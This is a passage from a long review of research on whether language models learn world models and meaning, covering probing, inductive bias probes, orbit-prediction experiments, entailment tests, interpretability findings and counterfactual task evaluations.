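Part of the problem was too little training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that performance was still improving after the single pass through the data that Vafa and colleagues used. After six passes over the same random walks, a model trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored 0.65 on compression, and 85 per cent of its routes were valid when three quarters of the turns were replaced.

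Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the original random-walks model and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could detect from the hidden state, with at least 90 per cent accuracy, that the taxi was there. To test whether the model used this information, they put the taxi one turn away from its destination and edited the hidden state to indicate another intersection, from which the destination was also one turn away but in a different direction. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It never chose that turn without the edit, and chose it 8 per cent of the time when the edit used a random intersection.

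The hidden states for thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for the right intersection weakens, the signal for a wrong one can become the stronger of the two. This happened mostly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of ordinary rides but 5.4 per cent of rides in a rerun of the map test, where they accounted for 57 per cent of the rides that ended in an illegal move. The random errors that Vafa and colleagues inserted for comparison did not cluster in this way, so the comparison could not rule out that the model had a good map and sometimes misused it.

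Compression failures had a similar cause. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which had failed the test, and found that the hidden states correctly encoded the shared intersection in every pair. The errors came later, as the continuations led into unfamiliar situations. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

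This applies only to the model trained on random walks. In the model trained on shortest routes, the same method reliably identified just 13 per cent of intersections. It is still a good example of nearly perfect prediction without much of a map, and the contrast suggests that the training data made most of the difference. The Othello models in the 2024 study showed the same pattern. The model trained on random games did well on both compression and distinction, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed as soon as someone replaced its moves.

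### The inductive bias probe

Researchers often want a model to do more than continue the sequences it was trained on. They hope that what it has learned will help with a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by looking at a model's inductive bias, the kind of rule it adopts when a few examples leave many rules open. The procedure, which they call an inductive bias probe, needs no access to hidden states:

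1. Choose a world that the model might have learned, which settles which inputs lead to the same state.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of 100 inputs with their labels.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on this dataset, which means training it further until it predicts the labels.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other inputs.
5. Repeat this with 100 different datasets, using a fresh copy each time, and compare the predictions.

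Accuracy would be meaningless here, because nothing determines the label of a state that the dataset leaves out. But a model that generalises by state should give two inputs in the same state the same label, whatever it is. The two scores are averages over pairs of inputs and over datasets:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

R-IB measures whether the model respects states, and D-IB whether it distinguishes them.

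The simplest world in the study is a line of positions, called a lattice. Vafa, in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it moves. Suppose the frog starts on pad 1, and take four inputs:

- A: right
- B: right, stay
- C: right, right
- D: right, right, stay

A and B end on pad 2, and C and D end on pad 3. Each dataset includes labels for only B and C. The table shows three imaginary models' predictions for A, B, C and D, in that order.

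| Labels of B and C | Uses the pad | Uses the last call | Treats all inputs alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 0, 1 | 0011 | 1010 | 0000 |
| 1, 0 | 1100 | 0101 | 1111 |
| 1, 1 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 |
| R-IB | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| D-IB | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The model that uses the last call fits every label it was given, but its R-IB is 0.5 because it sometimes gives different predictions for inputs that share a pad. The probe needs both scores because a model that treats all inputs alike gets a perfect R-IB. Even the ideal model has a D-IB of 0.5, since two pads get the same random label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

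### Lattices and Othello

All the models predicted legal moves on a five-pad lattice every time. After rescaling, a transformer scored 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them, while an LSTM, an older design that carries a running summary of the sequence, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The objective and the data were the same, so the architecture affected the scores. Scores were high for two or three pads and fell as the number of pads grew.

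In Othello, the transformer's top predicted move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time. It scored 0.70 for respecting boards and 0.62 for distinguishing them, while the same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining on 20 million games had therefore not made the model more likely to generalise by board.

Pretraining did teach the model something about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned both networks to report whether black or white had more discs, the pretrained one was right 95.6 per cent of the time and the other 75.4 per cent. The probe's task is less natural, since it labels whole boards at random and provides only 100 examples.

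The model was instead biased towards the set of legal next moves. Two different Othello boards can allow the same moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards that allowed different moves. All five kinds of network tested showed this gap, both in Othello and in the lattice. A model fine-tuned to write out the board often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves.

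One might expect this from next-token training, because in random games two boards that allow the same moves have the same best prediction for the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar structure in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. This made many mistakes harmless, because when the model mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at one was legal at the other too. The model could still distinguish the intersections. A model can therefore be biased towards legal moves and have a detailed map, just as the Othello results can be consistent with probes that find the board in a model's hidden states.

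### Orbits and the law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and tides, which ellipses do not explain. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained to predict orbits would get from Kepler to Newton.

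They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in those positions (R² above 0.9999). They then ran a version of the inductive bias probe, fine-tuning copies of the model to predict simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

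In a more direct test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet. The orbit of a light planet does not reveal its mass, so they included two correct forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They then used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. Given the predictions for five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

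F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)).

If m₁ is in solar masses, as in the simulation, no planet is heavier than 0.001, so the formula gives about 0.54 for every planet at every distance. The search allowed sines and cosines, and such a program will return something odd when the predictions contain no simple rule, so it would be a mistake to treat the formula as the model's law of gravity. When the researchers gave the true states to a simple method that copies the answers of the nearest examples, the search found Newton's law all five times.

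### Three changes to the orbit model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to particular choices in this set-up. For the original model, Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and made each bin a token, with an embedding that started out random. The model therefore had to learn from the orbits that bin 3,500 was next to bin 3,501, and it had learned such relationships only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to read the coordinates off the trained embeddings with a linear probe, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clusters. A model that places the planet so imprecisely will have trouble computing its distance from the sun, although it might store positions in a form that a linear probe misses.

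Finer bins make predictions more exact but the map harder to learn. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

Liu and colleagues therefore gave a new model continuous coordinates and trained it to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates and found that they worked less well than bins. At first, each small error in the new model's output became part of the input for its next prediction, and the planets in its predictions fell into the sun or flew off. Liu and colleagues fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to correct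 for errors. It then predicted orbits more accurately than the best model with bins, at every amount of data they tried.

The new model still represented orbits more like Kepler, who described them as ellipses, than like Newton, who explained them by gravitational force. With the last 100 positions as input, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues restricted the input to the last two positions, the results reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

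Newtonian mechanics explains why two positions are enough. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

The model already has the two positions, so it only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. This makes its success less surprising. The success also depended on another simplification in the new data, where every sun had the same mass. In the original study, the suns' masses varied tenfold. A model with only two positions cannot work out a sun's mass, so it could not have computed the forces in the original data.

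The training data also didn't favor computing forces over fitting ellipses. In both studies each planet responded only to its sun's gravity, so every bound orbit was an ellipse, and the original simulation computed the positions with Kepler's equation. A model that fits ellipses has therefore learned a true rule about these data. It also made better long-range predictions than the model that computed forces, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise.

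The two groups disagree less than it might seem. Vafa told MIT that his team was asking what models have done "so far", not what they could ever do. Liu and colleagues show that whether a model learns Newton's law depends on how it receives positions, how much of the past it can see and how training penalises errors. The objective of predicting what comes next was the same throughout, so it can't explain the failure by itself, but it also wasn't enough to make the models learn Newton's law.

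### Whether fine-tuning hid the physics

In a second reply, *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) question the test. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the pretrained model unchanged and trained a linear probe on its hidden states. In solar systems unlike those in training, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had made speed and distance harder to recover from the hidden states, perhaps because all the stars in the fine-tuning data had the same mass and the examples were too uniform. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so much of the first probe's accuracy came from what the pretrained model had computed.

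Poor predictions after fine-tuning are therefore weak evidence that the physics was missing beforehand. But the probe is weaker evidence than its correlation of 0.91 suggests. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted had a 1/r² term, but it added a leftover expression instead of multiplying by the masses. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also points out that a high R² can occur whether the quantity is one of the main ways in which the hidden states vary or a minor part of a very large collection of features. The same caution applies to the ellipses and forces that Liu and colleagues found. Neither group's probes show whether a model would build on these quantities when it learns something new, which Vafa and colleagues set out to measure.

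### From orbits to language models

The orbit models were trained only on positions. A language model's training text includes physics textbooks that state the law of gravity, work through examples and apply it to cannonballs, so the model does not have to discover the law from orbits. The text also covers so many tasks that a shortcut for one will often fail on another.

However, a model that has learned a law from text may not apply it. In 2025 Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) 450 positions of a planet and ten values of the force, and asked them to predict the remaining force values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models were not told that the values were forces, so they had to infer this from ten numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, the models were not fine-tuned for it, and current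 models are considerably stronger.

In the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues also gave language models puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 on compression. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the score is weak evidence about current models, but the result shows that a language model could give correct final answers without consistently tracking which arrangements were still possible.

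The taxi results suggest where to look for such gaps in newer systems. People's writing resembles the shortest routes more than the random walks, because writers mostly work toward a planned point and remove their mistakes before anyone reads the text. A user who asks for help halfway through a botched repair or an abandoned proof is like a driver asking for directions after a detour. Language models were trained on far more varied text than the taxi models, including forum threads full of mistakes and corrections, so they may handle such requests much better. A test that uses only ordinary, polished text would not show whether they do.

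## Looking for meaning inside models trained on ordinary text

Researchers who study models of ordinary text choose something they can check, such as whether one sentence entails another or where a city is, and look for it in the model's probabilities or hidden states. They do this because ordinary text, such as a newspaper article, has no underlying street map or Othello board to compare with the hidden states. They also need a baseline that clearly lacks the kind of meaning in question, because simple word statistics can do surprisingly well on these tests.

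### Training on shuffled sentences

In 2021 masked models such as BERT did very well on standard language tests, and some researchers thought this was because pretraining had taught them grammar and sentence meaning. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* by removing most of the grammar from the training text. They pretrained RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model much like BERT, on books and Wikipedia articles after shuffling the words within every sentence. "The dog chased the postman" might become "postman the dog chased the", which no longer shows who chased whom. They then fine-tuned the model on normal sentences for tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

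Shuffling lowered the scores by only 3.3 points on average. On a large entailment dataset, accuracy fell from 86.1 to 82.6 per cent. On PAWS, a paraphrase test whose sentence pairs share most of their words but may differ in word order, accuracy fell from 94.5 to 89.7 per cent. Another model, pretrained on words drawn at random according to their frequency, lost 18 points on average and scored 58.6 per cent on PAWS. Most of the benefit of pretraining therefore came from learning which words occur together in a sentence.

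The model could have learned about word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too, accuracy at spotting duplicate questions barely changed, but accuracy on PAWS fell noticeably. So some tasks hardly needed word order, and for others the model learned it during fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the shuffled model did much worse than the normal one on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where another noun separates the subject from its verb. It preferred the right verb form 59 per cent of the time, compared with 91 per cent for the normal model and 50 per cent by chance.

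A probe for grammatical structure did not reflect this difference reliably. On one dataset it scored 80 per cent for the normal model and 69 for the model pretrained on shuffled text, but 74 for the model pretrained on random words, which had no grammar to learn from. Good scores on such a probe or after fine-tuning were therefore weak evidence that masked models had learned what sentences mean. The verb test shows that normal pretraining did teach word order, but most of the standard tasks barely measured that knowledge.

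### The entailment test on real models

The entailment theorem suggests a test that needs neither fine-tuning nor a probe. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied it to the smallest and largest models in six families, from GPT-2 to Llama-2 and its chat version. For two sentences x and y, they computed

S = ln [p(xy)/p(x$)] − ln [p(yy)/p(y$)],

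where $ marks the end of the text. If writers avoid redundancy, as the theory's Gricean speakers do, S should be close to zero when x entails y and higher when y adds something new. It should be very low when y contradicts x.

On four broad datasets of sentence pairs, S distinguished entailed pairs from the rest better than chance, and better than a baseline that used only sentence length. But entailed pairs got the higher scores, which is the opposite of the theory's prediction. Contradictions could explain some of this, since they should score low anyway, but the pattern was similar when Merrill and colleagues left them out. Models that predicted web text better also did better on this flipped test. In Pythia-12B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training, performance on three of the datasets rose sharply after about a billion tokens, very early in training.

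The likely reason for the reversal is that people often say redundant things. Merrill and colleagues took runs of six sentences from books, articles and reviews, then used two classifiers and a manual check to find cases where the first five sentences entailed the sixth. These made up 0.24 per cent of runs from Wikipedia and 1.88 per cent of runs from a collection of news stories. A Gricean speaker who could instead say something equally short that conveyed 10 nats of information would choose the entailed sentence with a probability of at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000 (the paper rounds this to 1 in 100,000). Entailed sentences were much more common than that even on Wikipedia, at about 1 in 400.

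About 44 per cent of the entailed sentences repeated an earlier statement, and 36 per cent gave a summary or conclusion. One reviewer complained about a lemon in a beer and then added that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another listed several faults in a restaurant's oysters and then said they were disappointing.

Merrill and colleagues tested whether the reversal occurs because writers repeat themselves in case readers miss something. If so, saying x several times before y should restore the original direction, because the reader would then be sure to have understood x. The flipped test still worked. They think explanations are a more promising answer. A writer is more likely to add a list of faults because it makes the verdict on the oysters easier to follow. However, this does not explain why the results varied between targeted sets of sentences. Pairs testing passives or words like "all"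 and "some" followed the flipped direction, while pairs testing "and" and "or" followed the original one, and pairs about numbers mostly did too. The models could also be partly responsible, since transformers tend to copy earlier text and may overestimate p(yy).

The reversal makes the result harder to interpret. The theorem gave a reason to connect the original test with entailment, but nobody has proved anything similar for the reversed test. Entailed sentences may stay closer to the topic of the sentence before them, which would lead any good predictor to give them higher probability, and a length baseline does not rule this out. The experiment does show that the probabilities of models trained on ordinary text contain some information about entailment, even in base models not trained on labelled pairs.

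### Clark Kent and the first person in space

Replacing one name for something with another usually doesn't change whether a sentence is true, so "He speaks Lao" is equivalent to "He speaks the official language of Laos". After verbs such as "believes" and "wants", however, the replacement can make a true sentence false. Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is, even though they are the same person. Philosophers call this referential opacity.

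Wu and colleagues, whose models learned the artificial language of T and F, also tested whether GPT-2-XL and BERT-large represented this difference. They used pairs such as "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space", and included only identities the model could complete correctly. A probe classified the pairs as equivalent or not with 100 per cent accuracy.

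But the probe could have done this just by recognising the verb. Wu and colleagues therefore joined two clauses, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and replaced an expression in only one of them. Every sentence contained both kinds of verb, so the probe had to identify which verb applied to the replaced expression. Its accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 per cent for BERT, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

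This failure does not prove that the models lacked the distinction, since Wu and colleagues' masked model could evaluate sentences of T and F even though a simple probe found nothing. Both models are tiny by current standards. The fall from 100 to 50 per cent is still a good reason to be cautious about probes, because the perfect score had depended on a single word.

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues examined a related ability in a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each change the state of an object, and one may not know what the other did, so a character's belief can differ from the facts. By intervening on the model's internal computations, they traced its answers to what they call lookbacks, in which the model retrieves details from earlier in the story when a question requires them. This is causal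 evidence that a language model can track who believes what. The model had also been post-trained, so the experiment does not show how much of the ability came from predicting text.

### Colours and compass points

One idea from the thought experiments was to tell a text-only model what a few of its colour words stand for and see whether it can work out the rest. Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tried this with both colours and directions, using GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models. They represented directions as grids of 0s with a single 1, so that a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast", and colours as RGB codes, which give the amounts of red, green and blue. The prompt gave examples for some words, such as "north" and "east", and the model, with its weights unchanged, had to name cases of others, such as "south" and "west".

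Web pages often list colours with their codes, so a model could have memorised the answers. To control for this, Patel and Pavlick rotated the space of colours, so that "red" had another colour's code but the relations between the colours stayed the same. They also rotated the compass directions and swapped pairs such as "left" and "right". As a further control, they assigned the words at random, which destroyed the relations.

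| GPT-3's first answer correct (%) | True meanings | Rotated or swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions, such as "left" and "top" | 28 | 27 | 13 |
| Compass directions | 30 | 29 | 8 |
| Colours | 23 | 21 | 11 |

Rotation barely changed the scores, while random assignment at least halved them. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that the natural explanation for the colour results is that the model had learned how the colours relate to one another. The GPT-2 models got at most 14 per cent right on the true or rotated meanings, about the same as guessing among the direction words.

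The scores were low, though, and the marking was generous enough to count "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". Patel and Pavlick also report higher figures, such as 64 per cent for positions, which give credit if any of three answers is right. But there were only six position words, so three different guesses would include the right one half the time. The experiment is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 had learned some of the structure of these concepts from text, although the "world" in which it found south was also text.

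Text may also convey some parts of this structure better than others. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues found that the match Williams discusses between colour words and perceived colours was closer for warm colours than for cool ones.

Similar structure extends beyond colours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes a comparison of 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. Researchers could fit accurate linear mappings between the two kinds of representation, and larger models tended to match better. In Bender and Koller's story, a model has a pile of photographs and a pile of text. If the word "dog" has roughly the same place among words as pictures of dogs have among pictures, a limited number of labelled pictures could help the model connect many other words to their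 images.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2 base models. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the hidden state at the last token of its name. They did the same for the years of death of 37,539 historical figures. For the largest model, R² on names outside the probes' training data was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Non-linear probes did little better.

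Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a model could produce such a map without representing distance. If it represented only which country each place was in, a probe could learn each country's coordinates from its training examples and put Lyon and Marseille at the same point in the middle of France. To test this, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give an error of 50 per cent. Leaving out the country raised the error from 7 to 16 per cent. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right coordinates. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions.

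*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis with static embeddings, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it. One version averaged the lists for the words in a place's name. Another used a list for each Wikipedia article, to keep places with similar names distinct.

| Representation of places | R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) |
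|---|---|---|
| Average of static word embeddings (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 |
| Static embedding of the Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 |

Word associations account for much of the probes' success. When Barenholtz looked for words whose embeddings resembled those of eastern or western places, the eastern ones included British spellings such as "organising" and the western ones included American universities. Predicting each place's location as the average coordinates of its country would give an R² of about 0.96, higher than Llama-2's. None of the representations ordered places well within a country. For historical figures, knowing the century was enough for an R² of almost exactly 1.

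But R² makes the static embeddings look closer to the language models than they are. The Wikipedia embeddings match Pythia's R², yet their median error is twice as large. They also had an advantage, because each name was already matched to the place it referred to. When Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's hidden states that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe still found some order among places within a country, with correlations of about 0.5. Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding is not enough to show that language models have an internal model of the world, not that they lack one.

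Word associations can themselves produce a map, so the two are not alternatives. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) proves that simple word embeddings will arrange places as a curved sheet if how often two places are mentioned together depends mainly on the distance between them. By the same reasoning, historical dates form a curved line and cyclical times form a circle. The theory's predictions also fit larger language models, although the proof covers only word embeddings. Text statistics can therefore contain real geography, consistent with the traces argument.

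A model may encode this geography without using it. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that responded to location or date and whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probes, which is evidence that the model reads or writes this information. Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by moving cities' hidden states, but they would have seen the same result if the edited direction mainly encoded countries. A better experiment would shift a city's represented location a short way within its country and check whether the model's answers about nearby towns changed to match.

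Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) reports that models with more than 2 billion parameters have internal directions that distinguish improbable events from impossible ones. When people were evenly split over whether an event was impossible, the models' estimates were also close to 50 per cent. The models may have learned how the world works or how people write about it, and their agreement with people's judgments doesn't show which.

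### Three kinds of understanding

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) propose that understanding consists of grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a network carries out.

Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model can make these connections with a feature, a direction in its hidden states that corresponds to some property or object. Models seem to store more features than they have neurons by letting the directions overlap. Researchers separate the features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct each hidden state from a few features in a long list.

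In 2024, Anthropic researchers used this method to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active for descriptions of the bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and strongly active only for the bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge, so the feature influenced the model's output. However, Claude 3 Sonnet could process images, so the octopus argument does not apply to it. Researchers also still debate how reliably sparse autoencoders find a model's real features.

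Beckmann and Queloz describe state-of-the-world understanding as connecting concepts into facts. Interventions on language models suggest that this happens largely in the layers that process each token separately. When the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge is active, learned weights in these layers can activate a feature for "in San Francisco", which the model can then retrieve at later tokens. Facts can also change as a text goes on. Beckmann and Queloz's main example of this is the Othello model, which updates its representation of the board after every move, though they acknowledge that a 64-square board is far simpler than the world.

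Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. The clearest example is a small transformer trained on addition that wraps around at 113, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent, but only when training also penalised large weights. This penalty favours a compact rule over a long list of answers.

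Researchers then worked out the rule. The model treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds two angles with the usual formulas, such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where the sum covers about five values of k. With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1, but its neighbours score 0.998, which is too close to be reliable. Higher values of k separate neighbouring numbers but give high scores to some distant ones. Only the right answer scores 1 for every k, so it wins when the model adds the scores together.

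This model learned only sums, so it shows what the training method can produce but not what a model learns from ordinary text. However, researchers have found related circuits in large language models. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 uses one mechanism to estimate the answer at around 92 and others to work out its last digits, then combines the results to get 95.

These examples are strong evidence that language models do more than store which words follow which. They show understanding only if understanding consists of connections between concepts, an idea that fits the conceptual-role view well. Someone who thinks meaning requires contact with things outside language could accept all the findings about circuits and still deny that the addition model understands what its numbers stand for.

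### Many mechanisms at once

Even when a model has a mechanism that deserves to be called understanding, it may also have cruder ones for the same task, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 uses one pathway that responds to "plays" and "sport" by making all sports more likely, and another that connects Jordan's name with basketball. Both make "basketball" more likely, but the first would be just as active if the sentence named a tennis player.

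In 2025, Merullo and colleagues tried to separate such mechanisms by measuring how much small changes to different weights increased the loss, averaged over many inputs. When they removed the weights that mattered least on average, the models recited less memorised text and got worse at answering questions from memory. The models mostly kept their ability to reason logically and to answer questions whose answers were in the supplied text. Recall and reasoning therefore depend partly on different weights, so a model's success at one is limited evidence of its ability at the other.

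Mechanisms inside a model can also compete. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to how plausible the sentences are, can override it. For example, "All apples are edible fruits" and "All edible fruits are fruits" imply that all apples are fruits. Likewise, "All apples are vegetations" and "All vegetations are institutions" imply that some apples are institutions (assuming that there are apples), but models are less likely to accept this conclusion.

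Examining a model's internals can therefore show how it reached an answer, which a test score cannot, but finding a good mechanism does not establish how often that mechanism determines what the model writes. Someone who had found only the logical circuit, for example, would have expected the model to accept both arguments about apples equally often. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that methods for matching internal features to everyday psychological terms are too fragile to rely on unless researchers combine them with demanding behavioural tests in many contexts.

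## Behavioural tests that set meaning against familiar wording

Researchers running a behavioural test see only what a model writes, so they need questions whose answers reveal something about how the model reached them. "The capital of France is" makes a poor test, because a model that has some grasp of France and one that has only seen the phrase thousands of times will both continue with "Paris". A question is informative when a model relying on the meaning of the input would answer differently from one relying on familiar wording.

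### Robins, birds and overlapping words

Masked models failed some of the early tests of this kind. In 2020 Allyson Ettinger gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and compared the probabilities of "bird" and "tree". BERT always gave the true completion the higher probability in the sentences without "not", but never in the sentences with "not". Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze reported the same weakness that year in models that completed "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". When they put a misleading word first, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", the models tended to fill the blank with "talk".

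These tests partly measured what people tend to write. People rarely write that a robin is not a tree, so masked-token training gave BERT little basis for predicting it. BERT did much better on negations that people might use, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", where the true answer is "easy".

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published HANS, a test of entailment. In one item, the model must decide whether "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". It doesn't, though every word of the second sentence appears in the first. A version of BERT fine-tuned on a large entailment dataset scored 84 per cent on ordinary items from that dataset. On the HANS pairs without entailment, it scored below 20 per cent for each of the three types of overlap, where guessing would score 50. Overlapping words had nearly always gone with entailment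 in the fine-tuning data, so BERT could do well there by relying on overlap. It did far better on HANS once the researchers added similar examples to the fine-tuning data, which suggests that it had failed because of the original data rather than an inability to learn anything else.

Later models can handle much harder negations. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the negation of a logical formula from four options. OpenAI's o1 was right at least 95 per cent of the time when the formulas were nested four levels deep, and 62 to 80 per cent at twelve levels. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from around 80 per cent to between 23 and 40 per cent over the same increase in depth. Both models could usually negate the shorter formulas, so their difficulty was in keeping track of longer ones.

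### Ordinary tasks with altered rules

A model can add 14 and 57 by doing the arithmetic or by recalling what usually follows "14 + 57 =". To tell which, researchers can ask for the sum in base 8, where each place is worth eight times the one to its right. Four plus seven is eleven, or one eight and three, so you write 3 and carry 1. The answer is 73, while the familiar answer is 71. This example comes from *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), which uses a type of test that *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) had applied to 11 tasks. The 2023 paper's other alterations included a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and a chessboard with the knights' and bishops' starting positions swapped.

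A model might fail because it has missed the instruction to use a different rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easy question to each task, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (the answer is 20). GPT-4 usually answered these questions correctly but still did much worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. So did GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. Most scores stayed above chance, but some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

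The altered tasks may have been harder as well as less familiar, and Wu and colleagues accept that they could not make every pair of tasks equally difficult. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and a musician asked for a note from "Twinkle Twinkle Little Star" in an unusual key may have to recall it in the usual key and then convert it. But difficulty doesn't easily explain why all the models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to the ordinary base 10. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so the models' training text probably included more examples of them. GPT-4 also did best with the one altered guitar tuning that guitarists often use.

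Models that did well on a task under the usual rules also tended to do well under the altered rules, and the same problems tended to be hard in both versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist, which fits the mixture of mechanisms that researchers have since found inside models.

One of the 11 tasks, which resembles HANS, asked models to decide whether premises entailed a conclusion, with some premises contradicting common sense. All the models were more accurate when more of the premises were true in the real world. They were also more accurate when the conclusion was true and followed from the premises, or was false and didn't follow. The models were still using something other than the logic, though they no longer relied on overlapping words as BERT had. All four models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date.

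### Famous puzzles made easy

Changing a rule usually makes a task both less familiar and harder. Malek and colleagues avoided this by taking 97 well-known puzzles and changing a few words or numbers to make the answer obvious. In one original, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The solver must decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, because the three numbers leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3, and every meeting changes all three remainders in the same way, so the remainders always differ. If all the chameleons matched, two of the numbers would be zero and would have the same remainder.

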